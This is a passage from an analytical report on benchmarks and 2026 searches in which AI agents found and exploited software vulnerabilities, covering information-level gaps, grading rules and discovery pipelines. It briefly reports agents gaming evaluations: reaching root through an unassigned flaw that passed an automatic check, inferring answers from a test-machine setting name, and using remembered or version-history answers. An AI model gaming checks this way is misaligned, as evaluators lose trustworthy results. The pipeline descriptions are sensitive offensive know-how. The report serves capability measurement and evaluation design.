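The flaws in CyberGym are memory errors, and the agent only has to trigger them. Wang and colleagues defined four levels of information. At level 0 the agent has only the source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw (median length 24 words), which usually covers its type, cause and approximate location. Level 2 adds a crash trace, which lists the functions and lines that were active when the program failed. Level 3 adds the patch and the corrected source code.

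GPT-4.1, running in the open-source scaffold OpenHands, triggered 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Wang and colleagues report that the crash trace and the patch raised its success rate much further. More than 90% of attempts failed even with the description, so knowing roughly where the flaw was and what caused it was usually not enough. Building the input was also hard. About two thirds of the flaws in the benchmark have a known triggering input longer than 100 bytes, and agents succeeded on only around 10% of those.

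Wang and colleagues also looked separately at the 142 flaws published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4.1 triggered five of them without descriptions (3.5%) and eight with descriptions (5.6%). Its rate without descriptions was about the same for new flaws as for the whole set, so it does not seem to have made up for the missing descriptions by recalling flaws from its training data. With descriptions, it triggered more of the older flaws (9.7%). A description might help a model recall training data, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

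CyberGym's scoring is stricter than CVE-Bench's. The input must crash the program before the patch but not after it, so triggering a different flaw usually counts as a failure. Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that still crashed the patched programs. Thirty-five of these also crashed the newest versions and revealed nine previously unreported flaws. A real discovery can therefore earn no credit, as with the team's extra flaw on flusity-CMS. CyberGym's rule tends to widen the gap, while accepting any flaw, as CVE-Bench does, tends to narrow it.

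Researchers disagree about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 because it resembles the position of a developer with a bug report, and argues that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues consider level 3 realistic for one-day attacks, because attackers routinely study patches to learn how to attack unpatched systems. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, object that even level 1 can name the vulnerable function, which a person hunting for new flaws would not know. No single level is realistic for all three cases, because the developer, the attacker with a patch and the bug hunter start with different information.

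Scores on CyberGym have risen steeply since 2025. Wang and colleagues reported a best result of 22%, for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a sample of 300 flaws. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are presumably level 1 scores, since that is the benchmark's main task. If so, the newest models can turn a short description into a triggering input for about five flaws in six. Their scores could also drop much more than GPT-4.1's could when the description is removed, but measuring that drop would require an equally recent score from source code alone.

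### Recent models with little information

SEC-bench Pro tests how well such models do with less information than a description of the flaw provides. It contains 344 published flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine in the Firefox browser) and 137 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives the relevant source files or folders, the class of flaw and the kind of error it should produce. Lee and colleagues withheld each flaw's cause and exact location, prohibited fuzzing and allowed 90 minutes per flaw.

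GPT-5.5, running in Codex, triggered 201 of the flaws, or 58%. It did much better on the Linux kernel (77%) than on the JavaScript engines V8 (48%) and SpiderMonkey (44%). Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how directly an attacker can reach the faulty code. A program makes requests to the kernel through a documented interface, while an attack on a JavaScript engine has to get the engine's compiler into a particular internal state. An agent given the same amount of information therefore has more left to work out on some targets than on others.

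Time also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 triggered only 31% of the flaws, but it ran out of time on 208 of the 344. It succeeded on 91% of the Linux flaws where it finished. Those flaws may have been easier, so it might not reach 91% overall with a longer limit. But its low score is partly due to slow work, not necessarily a lack of ideas.

SEC-bench Pro has only one information level, so it cannot be used to measure how success rates change when an agent gets more information. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has three. Its web tasks use 110 flaws planted or reproduced in 15 real applications. At the first level, the agent receives only the application's address. The second level adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the third adds the class of flaw on each page. GPT-5.5 in Codex exploited 16.1% of the flaws with only the application's address and 33.0% with the more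 concrete hints.

These rates are lower than the 58% on SEC-bench Pro, but the tasks are very different. Each application contains about seven flaws on average, and an agent given only the address has to find as many as it can in one session. It also has no source code, so it can learn about the application only by using it. Even with the hints, GPT-5.5 missed two thirds of the flaws. Liu and colleagues deliberately included pages and inputs that are hard to discover, and a class name and page address do not reveal which input on the page is vulnerable.

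Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks that begin after a break-in, where the agent has to spread through an internal network. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of these tasks when given only an entry point and 46.3% when given more concrete hints, which at the highest level include a map of the network and its known flaws. Even with the hints, it failed more than half of the tasks. Information about individual flaws doesn't prevent the errors that Liu and colleagues observed in long attacks, where agents broke down partway through a chain of steps or entered decoy machines.

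### The results side by side

The table includes only results whose information level is clear.

| Benchmark and year | Agent | Information | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, 2025 | GPT-4o, best scaffold in each setting | None / CVE description | 10% / 12.5% | 5 |
| BountyBench, 2025 | o3 in Codex | None / full report | 12.5% / 47.5% | Up to 3 |
| BountyBench, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple scaffold | None / full report | 5% / 67.5% | Up to 3 |
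| BountyBench, 2025 | GPT-4.1, simple scaffold | None / full report | 0% / 55% | Up to 3 |
| CyberGym, 2025 | GPT-4.1 in OpenHands | Source code / source code and description | 3.5% / 9.4% | 1 |
| AgentCyberRange web tasks, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Address / address and concrete hints | 16.1% / 33.0% | Average of 3 runs |
| SEC-bench Pro, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Source paths, class and expected error | 58.4% | 1 |

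Information levels can be compared only within a row. GPT-4.1 scored 55% on BountyBench with a report and 9.4% on CyberGym with a description, but the gap doesn't measure how much more useful a report is, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. On BountyBench, the model had three attempts and a script to check its work, and most of the flaws were in web software and Python packages. On CyberGym, it had to build precise inputs for large C and C++ programs.

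Comparing two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of giving an agent more information, even when they share a model and a target. GPT-5.5 triggered 48% of the V8 flaws in SEC-bench Pro, where it wasn't given the patches, and 66% of those in ExploitBench, where it was. The patches might explain the difference, but so might the choice of flaws, the scaffold or the time limit.

Grading alone can cut an agent's count of successes by about half. Lee and colleagues regraded their runs with a rule like CyberGym's that requires the input to crash the old version and leave the patched one running cleanly. The rule rejected 204 of 464 successes, often because the patched program stopped with a harmless error. GPT-5.5's count on the Linux kernel fell from 106 flaws to 52. The strict rule penalised the strongest agents most, so it would also distort comparisons between models.

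### Three ways to measure the gap

The size of a gap also depends on how it is calculated, as EVMbench (February 2026) shows. It tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the benchmark has 120 flaws from 40 collections of audited code and three tasks: finding flaws, fixing them and exploiting them on a private copy of the Ethereum blockchain. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the audit reports.

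Hints about where the flaw lay raised the success rate from 63% to 96% for exploits and from 39% to 94% for fixes. One can express these gains in three ways:

- The absolute gap is the rate with information minus the rate without it, in percentage points.
- The ratio is the rate with information divided by the rate without it.
- The share of failures removed is the absolute gap divided by the failure rate without information. For exploits, this is (96 − 63) / (100 − 63), or 89%.

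The hints raised agents' success rate by 55 points for fixing flaws and 33 points for exploiting them, or by factors of 2.4 and 1.5. By these two measures, the hints mattered much more for fixes. But they removed nearly the same share of failures, 90% for fixes and 89% for exploits. The increase in success rate was larger for fixes because agents failed at them more often without hints.

The share of failures removed fits EVMbench's conclusion, quoted in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Once told where to look, the agents could do nearly everything else. GPT-4o, by contrast, failed on CVE-Bench even when told what was wrong.

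The ratio hides this contrast, as the same calculation for the other benchmarks shows:

| Comparison | Absolute gap | Ratio | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment | 80 points | 13 | 86% |
| CVE-Bench, GPT-4o | 2.5 points | 1.3 | 3% |
| BountyBench, all eight agents | 43 points | 12 | 45% |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 5.9 points | 2.7 | 6% |
| AgentCyberRange web tasks, GPT-5.5 | 17 points | 2.0 | 20% |
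| EVMbench, exploits | 33 points | 1.5 | 89% |
| EVMbench, fixes | 55 points | 2.4 | 90% |

CVE-Bench and EVMbench's exploit task have similar ratios, 1.3 and 1.5, but giving agents more information removed almost none of the failures in CVE-Bench and nearly all of them in EVMbench's task. BountyBench's ratio is close to that of the 2024 experiment, but more than half of BountyBench's failures remained even when agents had the full report.

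A company that wants to know how many more of its systems become exploitable when a vulnerability's description appears needs the absolute gap. The share of failures removed is better for diagnosing why an agent failed, provided that information rarely turns a success into a failure. AutoGPT's results on CVE-Bench suggest that it sometimes does.

The ratio can give an estimate of how often an agent finds flaws by itself. If an agent exploits a flaw equally well whether it found the flaw or was told about it, then

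P(find) = success rate without information / success rate with information

For EVMbench this gives 63/96, or 66%, for exploits and 39/94, or 41%, for fixes. The assumption is strong and does not seem to hold for GPT-4 in 2024. The formula gives about 8%, but GPT-4 identified a third of the flaws. A low success rate without a description can therefore greatly understate how much an agent has worked out about its target.

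## Previously unknown vulnerabilities found by models in 2026

The benchmarks in the previous section test agents on flaws that somebody had already found or planted. In 2026, AI developers and outside researchers also had models search current software for unreported flaws. A model may know the class of an unreported flaw, but it cannot have learned a description of that flaw in training, as it might have for a simulated zero-day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as a main reason Anthropic turned from benchmarks to genuine zero-days when it tested that model.

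### No count of the misses

Researchers know how many flaws they put in a benchmark, but nobody knows how many a live program contains, so a search that finds ten may have found nearly all of them or hardly any. Without that total, researchers can't calculate a success rate, which they need to measure the description gap. A large number of discoveries may come from a capable agent, a large budget or a program with many flaws.

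A later search sets a minimum for how many flaws earlier ones missed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, to find 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Firefox's engineers had already used several generations of AI models to harden the browser, so those models had missed all 81, apart from any in code that Mozilla had added since.

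Developers can also measure how many flaws a model misses by testing it on software whose flaws they know. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3% in tests without source code, which means it missed about three flaws in five. Testers can calculate recall only for flaws they know about, so these flaws are again simulated zero-days. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a test from August 2026 in which a model searches code that contains a known flaw and earns points for any severe flaw it finds, known or new. The score gives credit for real discoveries but doesn't show what share of the flaws the model missed.

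### Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and asked it in one short paragraph to look for a vulnerability. By their account, the agent typically read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to check whether they were real, sometimes using a debugger. It then either reported a flaw, with an exploit to demonstrate it, or reported that it had found none.

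The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files, and told each to concentrate on a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same flaw. Another agent then screened out reports of flaws that were real but trivial.

Anthropic claimed thousands of high-severity and critical flaws. As evidence of their severity, it reported that security contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. The agreement is good, but Anthropic paid the reviewers. It also sends them the flaws it considers most severe, so the result may not hold for the others. The reviewers would also be more likely to agree with the model if they saw its rating before choosing their own. The review tested only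 the accuracy of the reports, so it could not show how many flaws the agents had missed.

Outsiders could check very little of this when the assessment appeared on 7 April 2026, because the software's makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. Instead, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, so once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the report existed in April, but not how the model found the flaw.

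The best-documented discovery is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. The flaw combines two mistakes, and an agent that dismissed either one on its own would have missed it. The first is a missing check that is harmless in normal use. The second is in code that seemed unreachable because a single number would have to meet two contradictory conditions, but an arithmetic overflow makes both conditions true at once.

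Anthropic found the vulnerability in a series of about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

They also report a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. It came from several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, but fuzzing had not found this flaw, which appears only when a video has an extreme and very unusual structure. Someone reading the code can see that two numbers would collide in that case.

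Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gives a remote attacker full control of some servers. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody helped it after the first prompt, whereas an outside company had needed human guidance to get the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw. The server accepted only requests that contained a value the attacker did not have, so the model worked out the value from other information the server gives away. The attack was also about five times too long for the available space, so the model split it across six requests.

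Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it did not manage to exploit any of them. In nearly a dozen cases, it did combine two to four kernel flaws into a working exploit for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. It also found a memory flaw in software that runs virtual machines, but could not build a working exploit for it.

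One of Anthropic's internal tests uses current software. Each model gets a single run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two lowest tiers, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, all on fully patched programs. The models had the same number of runs, so a broader search cannot explain the difference. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 in only about 0.14% of its runs, but many of the entry points may not lead to any exploitable flaw.

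### The same Firefox flaws with two models

Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Anthropic then measured how well its models could turn these flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 further attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full exploit.

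This comparison tests only exploitation, because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws and neither model had to search for them. It therefore gives no evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws. In the equation used earlier for the 2024 experiment, P(identify) was about 1 for both models, so they differed only in P(exploit, given identified). That probability rose about ninetyfold if both models made the same number of attempts.

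A model can score low on exploitation even when it succeeds at finding flaws, as GPT-4 did in 2024. Opus 4.6 could exploit almost none of the flaws it had found.

The figure of 181 counts successful attempts rather than separate flaws, so a few easy flaws could account for many of them. It also comes from Anthropic's test of its own model. Mythos Preview had a similarly large lead on ExploitBench, which outside researchers designed, when every model received the flaw and its patch.

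Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded more than half the time. Its training data may have covered some of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the exploits were about as sophisticated as those the model wrote for zero-days. The zero-days are a useful control, but the model's recall of known flaws could still have raised its success rate.

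### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a much larger search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber, which it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, which reports OpenAI's own figures, describes how separate groups of agents handled each stage. The first group picked out security-relevant parts of the kernel that a user with few privileges can reach. A second group searched those parts for possible flaws, and a third tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine. Other agents then wrote exploits for the most promising flaws, on machines with the usual protections switched on. Each exploit had to give an ordinary user root access, meaning full control of the machine.

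| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Whole kernel | More than 40 million lines of code |
| Parts selected for the search | About 2.8 million lines (7%), in 5,034 targets |
| Possible flaws, after 12 hours | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced, after another stage of 30 hours | 1,724 |
| Reproduced flaws judged to give root access | 1,238 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
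| Distinct flaws that were previously unknown | 588 |

The count of targets comes from ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, and the figure of 1,238 comes from Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*. Punto Informatico describes the 584 leads that the agents could not reproduce as false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model accounted for only 3% of them. If so, most of the 584 may be real bugs that the agents could not trigger.

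The agents exploited 1,169 (94%) of the 1,238 reproduced flaws that seemed to give root access. In 2024, GPT-4 had exploited one of the five flaws it identified. The 94% is higher because the agents chose which flaws looked exploitable, but exploiting a flaw they had already found was clearly no longer the main obstacle.

Only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The other 360, or 38%, are not zero-days in the sense used here. The total also depends partly on how the agents wrote their proposed patches, because OpenAI compared those patches to merge exploits that traced back to the same flaw, as Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* explains.

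Those 360 flaws could be used to estimate the missing success rate if we knew how many unfixed flaws of the same kind other people had already reported in the code that OpenAI searched. The published accounts don't include that total. If it were 600, for example, the agents' recall on those flaws would be 60%. Their recall on unknown flaws might be similar, or lower if other people tend to report the easier ones first.

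The October run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw. In July, OpenAI spent $513,690 on a run with the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced exploits for 166 flaws at about $3,090 each. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that both models used the same search tool. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and exploited 5.7 times as many flaws, so extra spending alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The change of model must have contributed, unless the kernel had become much easier to attack between July and October. In June, the count across OpenAI's security programme was 24 such exploits, according to The Hacker News (2026).

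OpenAI also claims that the agents invented exploitation techniques. In a sample of 166 exploits, its researchers found ten techniques that they had never seen, and outside specialists in kernel exploitation said they had not seen them either. If no specialist recognises a technique, the agents probably did not copy it from their training data. OpenAI has withheld the details for safety reasons and has not named the specialists, so other experts cannot yet judge how new the techniques are. The sample size equals the number of flaws exploited in July, so the techniques may have come from that run and the older model.

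Google's kernelCTF programme pays for exploits against a hardened version of the kernel, and had accepted 26 confirmed zero-day exploits for root access in 2026. In a smaller run on an adapted version of that target, OpenAI's agents produced 21 in 112 hours, for $32,936. This is only a rough comparison with other researchers. Google had not accepted the agents' exploits when OpenAI reported them, and OpenAI does not appear to have counted how many matched flaws that other entrants had found.

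### Reaching root through a different flaw

In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, each using the flaw the agent had been assigned. Human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits used a different zero-day. OpenAI then tightened the task's rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

These 20 are errors in a count of exploited flaws. They passed an automatic test for root access because the agents had gained control of the machine, and only a check of how the agents had done so revealed the mistake.

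The same 20 cases may be among the most interesting in the run for studying adaptation, but the final exploit may not show whether the agent adapted. An agent might have tried the assigned flaw, learned why it would not give root access, noticed a second flaw in the process and changed its plan. It might also have triggered the second flaw by accident and never realised that its exploit no longer depended on the first.

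Like AutoGPT on CVE-Bench, agents on ExploitGym sometimes exploited a flaw other than the intended one. They did so even though the benchmark, which covers 898 patched flaws, gave them a description of the intended flaw and an input that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and succeeded in 226 when any flaw counted, so about 31% of its successes used a different flaw. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 15 and 36, so 58% of its successes used a different flaw. The weaker model relied more on other flaws, perhaps because it turned to easier ones when it could not exploit the intended one.

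### What outsiders have confirmed

Software makers have confirmed some of the discoveries by fixing them. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that Google fixed a problem in Chrome's V8 engine that OpenAI's researchers had found with the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of the findings in Firefox, according to Hardwareluxx. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says GPT-6 Cyber found previously unknown high-severity flaws, but Mozilla's security team was an early user of the model and is not an independent judge.

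The Linux developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws OpenAI found by the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis. They had patches waiting for another 43, and 299 more were under public discussion. These figures confirm that many of the flaws were real, but some fixes may have followed reports from other people.

Before this run, kernel maintainers had already seen reports to their security mailing list rise from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, according to daily.dev's *Claude Code used to find remotely exploitable Linux kernel vulnerability*. The article adds that reports written with AI had turned from noise into legitimate findings. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a backlog of hundreds more possible kernel flaws awaiting human review. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that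 by 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, could write that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

Researchers who do not build models have also used them to find zero-days. The security company Forescout tested 50 models and discovered four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a widely used network program. Forescout's staff had missed one of these flaws when they analysed the code by hand, Infosecurity Magazine reports. *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes*, written by the developer of a team of agents, lists more than 20 CVE entries over a few months. These findings make it less likely that the model developers' results depend on secret help or favourable counting, though these projects also report their successes and rarely their misses.

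Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's models on a mock power plant. Its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, says that a model told "almost nothing" distinguished the industrial machines from the ordinary computers and found two zero-days in engineering software. This is closer to probing an unfamiliar target than searching labelled source files is. However, it is a single account of a success, and Dragos ran the test with OpenAI.

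The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a clear improvement over earlier models on the simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version completed one simulated network in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These tests support the claim that the model can carry out long attacks, but they did not cover Anthropic's zero-days.

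### Broad search or revised hypotheses

A confirmed zero-day shows that an agent reached a correct hypothesis about a flaw, but not how many wrong ones came before it or whether the agent learned from them. Many agents that each follow their first idea could make the same discoveries, as long as a reliable check rejects the wrong ideas. Some published details suggest that agents adapted, while others suggest this kind of filtering.

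| Case | Details that favour broad search with reliable checking | Details that favour revision within a run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw | About 1,000 parallel runs, most of which did not find it | Two mistakes that each looked harmless; the agent could run the system and use a debugger |
| FreeBSD exploit | Agents scanned hundreds of files | Workarounds for two specific obstacles |
| Firefox exploits | Several hundred attempts at flaws already found | A far higher success rate on the same flaws |
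| Finding the kernel flaws | 5,034 targets; separate agents to find and to test | Hardly any published |
| Exploiting the kernel flaws | Agents pursued only the most promising leads | New techniques; some agents reached root through another flaw |

Many weak agents can together find a flaw that any one of them would probably miss. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a particular flaw, 1,000 runs would find it 63% of the time. This can work even without feedback. In 2025, Sean Heelan found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel by giving OpenAI's o3 source code to read, without tools or a scaffold, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. The model could not test anything, so it cannot have learned from a failed attempt on the target. On a flaw that Heelan already knew, o3 succeeded in 8 of 100 runs, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability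 in the Linux Kernel*. At that rate, 28 runs would give a 90% chance of finding it at least once.

Access to source code also reduces the need to learn from failed attempts. An agent that can read the ticket site's code can see that the invoice page never checks who owns the invoice, without first sending requests that fail. Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave their agents source code in the searches described here. For closed-source programs, Anthropic had Mythos Preview reconstruct the source code and then check its ideas against the original program. An agent that works from a faulty reconstruction has to correct itself more often, but Anthropic could not yet publish any of the flaws it found this way.

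The 1,000 runs explain less about the OpenBSD discovery than their number suggests, because the agents were spread over different files and perhaps only a few concentrated on the right one. If ten did, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the flaw, the combined chance would be only about 1%. A broad search explains how some agent came to open that file, but the agent still needed a decent chance of recognising the flaw, whether by careful reading or by testing and revising its ideas.

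How reliably a flaw can be checked also matters. When a program breaks the rules for using memory, a standard tool can stop it and report the error. Anthropic had earlier used such a tool in reporting 112 flaws to Mozilla, which confirmed them all. The tool can't detect a site showing a customer someone else's invoice, because the program does nothing technically forbidden. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check with flaws of this kind, but say Mythos Preview found many, including ways to log in without a password. These would be harder to explain by broad search and automatic filtering, but again Anthropic could not give details.

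A crash detector or debugger can also help the agent during a run by showing it which part of an idea was wrong. Netskope's *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* (2026) describes a scaffold that gave an OpenAI model source code, a live target, debugger output and crash records so that it could keep improving its attempts. The security company confirmed several memory flaws in its own products. This fits the revision reading, but the evidence would be stronger if Netskope had repeated the search with the same budget and without the feedback.

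Exploiting a flaw is better evidence that a model can revise its plans than finding one. A reader can sometimes spot a flaw in code at once, but an exploit has to work on a running machine whose defences may block the first plan. Carlini and colleagues describe a FreeBSD flaw that, judging by the source code, they might have expected a standard defence to make unexploitable. Only an attempt to exploit it showed that the defence did not apply. Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models on the Firefox flaws and in the single-run test suggests that it does more within each run. The reason could be better revision, better first plans or more knowledge of exploitation.

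Complete transcripts would help to separate these explanations. They would show how many runs examined the right OpenBSD file and found nothing, how many ideas the successful agent rejected before the correct one, and whether a debugger result came just before each change of direction. For the 20 wrong-flaw exploits, they would show whether the agents switched flaws on purpose. Developers could also compare a single long run on one file with twenty short runs that share no memory, using the same total budget for each approach. If the long runs found more, the agents would be benefiting from their earlier attempts.

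## Whether the gap measures adaptive capability

Complete transcripts would show whether an agent changes its plans in response to evidence, but most published results are success rates. Reading the description gap as a measure of adaptation therefore takes an argument with five steps:

1. Agents do much worse without descriptions of the flaws.
2. Withholding a description makes the target unfamiliar to the agent.
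3. The extra work on an unfamiliar target consists mainly of probing it and revising hypotheses.
4. A wide gap therefore means weak adaptation, and a narrow gap means strong adaptation.
5. An agent's adaptation on these tasks predicts how well it will recover from errors in other long projects.

### How reliably the gap appears

In 2024 tests, GPT-4's success rate was 80 percentage points lower without vulnerability descriptions, and the success rate of the eight agents on BountyBench was 43 points lower without a bug report. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o's success rate was only 2.5 points lower without descriptions because it failed at most tasks either way. Agents therefore do much worse without descriptions only if they can use them when they have them.

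Paired results for the newest models are scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has stopped using CVE-Bench because its models now score too high for the test to be informative. The replacement benchmarks differ in how much information they give the agent, but they also use different flaws. On SEC-bench Pro, which withholds each flaw's cause and exact location, Astra scored 85%, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. On ExploitGym, which provides a description and an input that triggers the flaw, it scored 42%. The lower score isn't evidence that descriptions made Astra worse, because ExploitGym requires the agent to run code on the target, while SEC-bench Pro only requires it to trigger a flaw.

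AgentXploit-Bench, a test set introduced in *AgentXploit* (2026), contains 72 flaws from 12 projects and uses a separate program to check whether each attack worked. In one mode the agent receives a description of the flaw, and in another it has to find the same flaw itself. But the informed agent also learns which sensitive operation to target and what the attack should achieve, so here too the gap reflects more than the description.

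### What the model may remember

Memory of flaws from training is a poor explanation for the wide gap between GPT-4's scores with and without descriptions in the 2024 result. A model may have read about a flaw in training even if the experimenters withhold its description, but this would tend to raise the score without descriptions and so narrow the gap. Without descriptions, GPT-4 apparently identified none of the four flaws that predated its knowledge cutoff. With descriptions, it exploited all four and nine of the 11 that came later. If age made no difference, both failures would fall among the newer flaws 52% of the time, so this pattern is little evidence that memory helped.

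Memory is a bigger problem for newer models, which can do more with what they recall. Astra earned full marks on all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit from its assigned flaw. It then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to run code of its choice.

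Astra could do this because an old version of a program contains the flaw being tested and others that people discovered and fixed later. If a model's training data described any of these other flaws, the model may be able to get in another way. The test therefore needs both a flaw that the catalogue published after the model's cutoff and an installed version free of flaws that the training data could have described.

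OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement set of 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39% on this set. Memory need not explain the whole drop from 100%. The two figures may measure different things, because the 100% includes partial credit for intermediate steps, while OpenAI discusses the new results in terms of how often Astra ran code of its choice. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. During this test, Astra used two zero-days, which it can't have remembered.

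The answer can also leak from the test environment. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that an agent with a command line can sometimes find the real fix in a project's version history. It surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets and finds none that fully restricts what an agent can reach on the machine and over the network. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the name of a setting on the test machine included "single_true", and some early versions of Astra worked out from it that each question had exactly one right answer.

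Experimenters can prevent much of this. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a flaw is exploitable, removed the version history and kept the answers outside the agent's container. Its security experts wrote the answers themselves, so an agent couldn't find them online. Private software gives even better protection. SRE-Bench has agents work out how 262 compiled programs behave without the source code, and its developers built these from 19 programs of their own. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra can understand unfamiliar software, although the tasks involve analysing programs rather than finding flaws in them.

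Using "zero-day" loosely hides the problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the targets of the 2024 agent teams as "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities", but all 14 were simulated zero-days.

### Which flaw counts

An agent without a description may exploit a different flaw from the one in the test. Suppose that an agent tries 100 targets:

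| Flaw exploited | With descriptions | Without descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| The intended flaw | 60 | 20 |
| Only a different flaw | 5 | 15 |

The gap is 40 points if the grader accepts only the intended flaw and 30 if it accepts any flaw. The stricter rule counts 15 real attacks as failures, although some of them may have involved more adaptation than the successes did. The looser rule also credits attacks that the model remembered, as Astra did on ExploitBench.

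Lee and Brumley avoided using a language model as ExploitBench's judge because such judges make errors that vary by model. Their automatic grader checks what an exploit achieves, so it correctly recorded that Astra had run code, but it did not check which flaw Astra had used. ExploitGym uses an automatic check to confirm that the agent ran code on the target, then an AI judge to decide whether it used the intended flaw. Recording these results separately would let researchers calculate the gap with or without exploits that used a different flaw.

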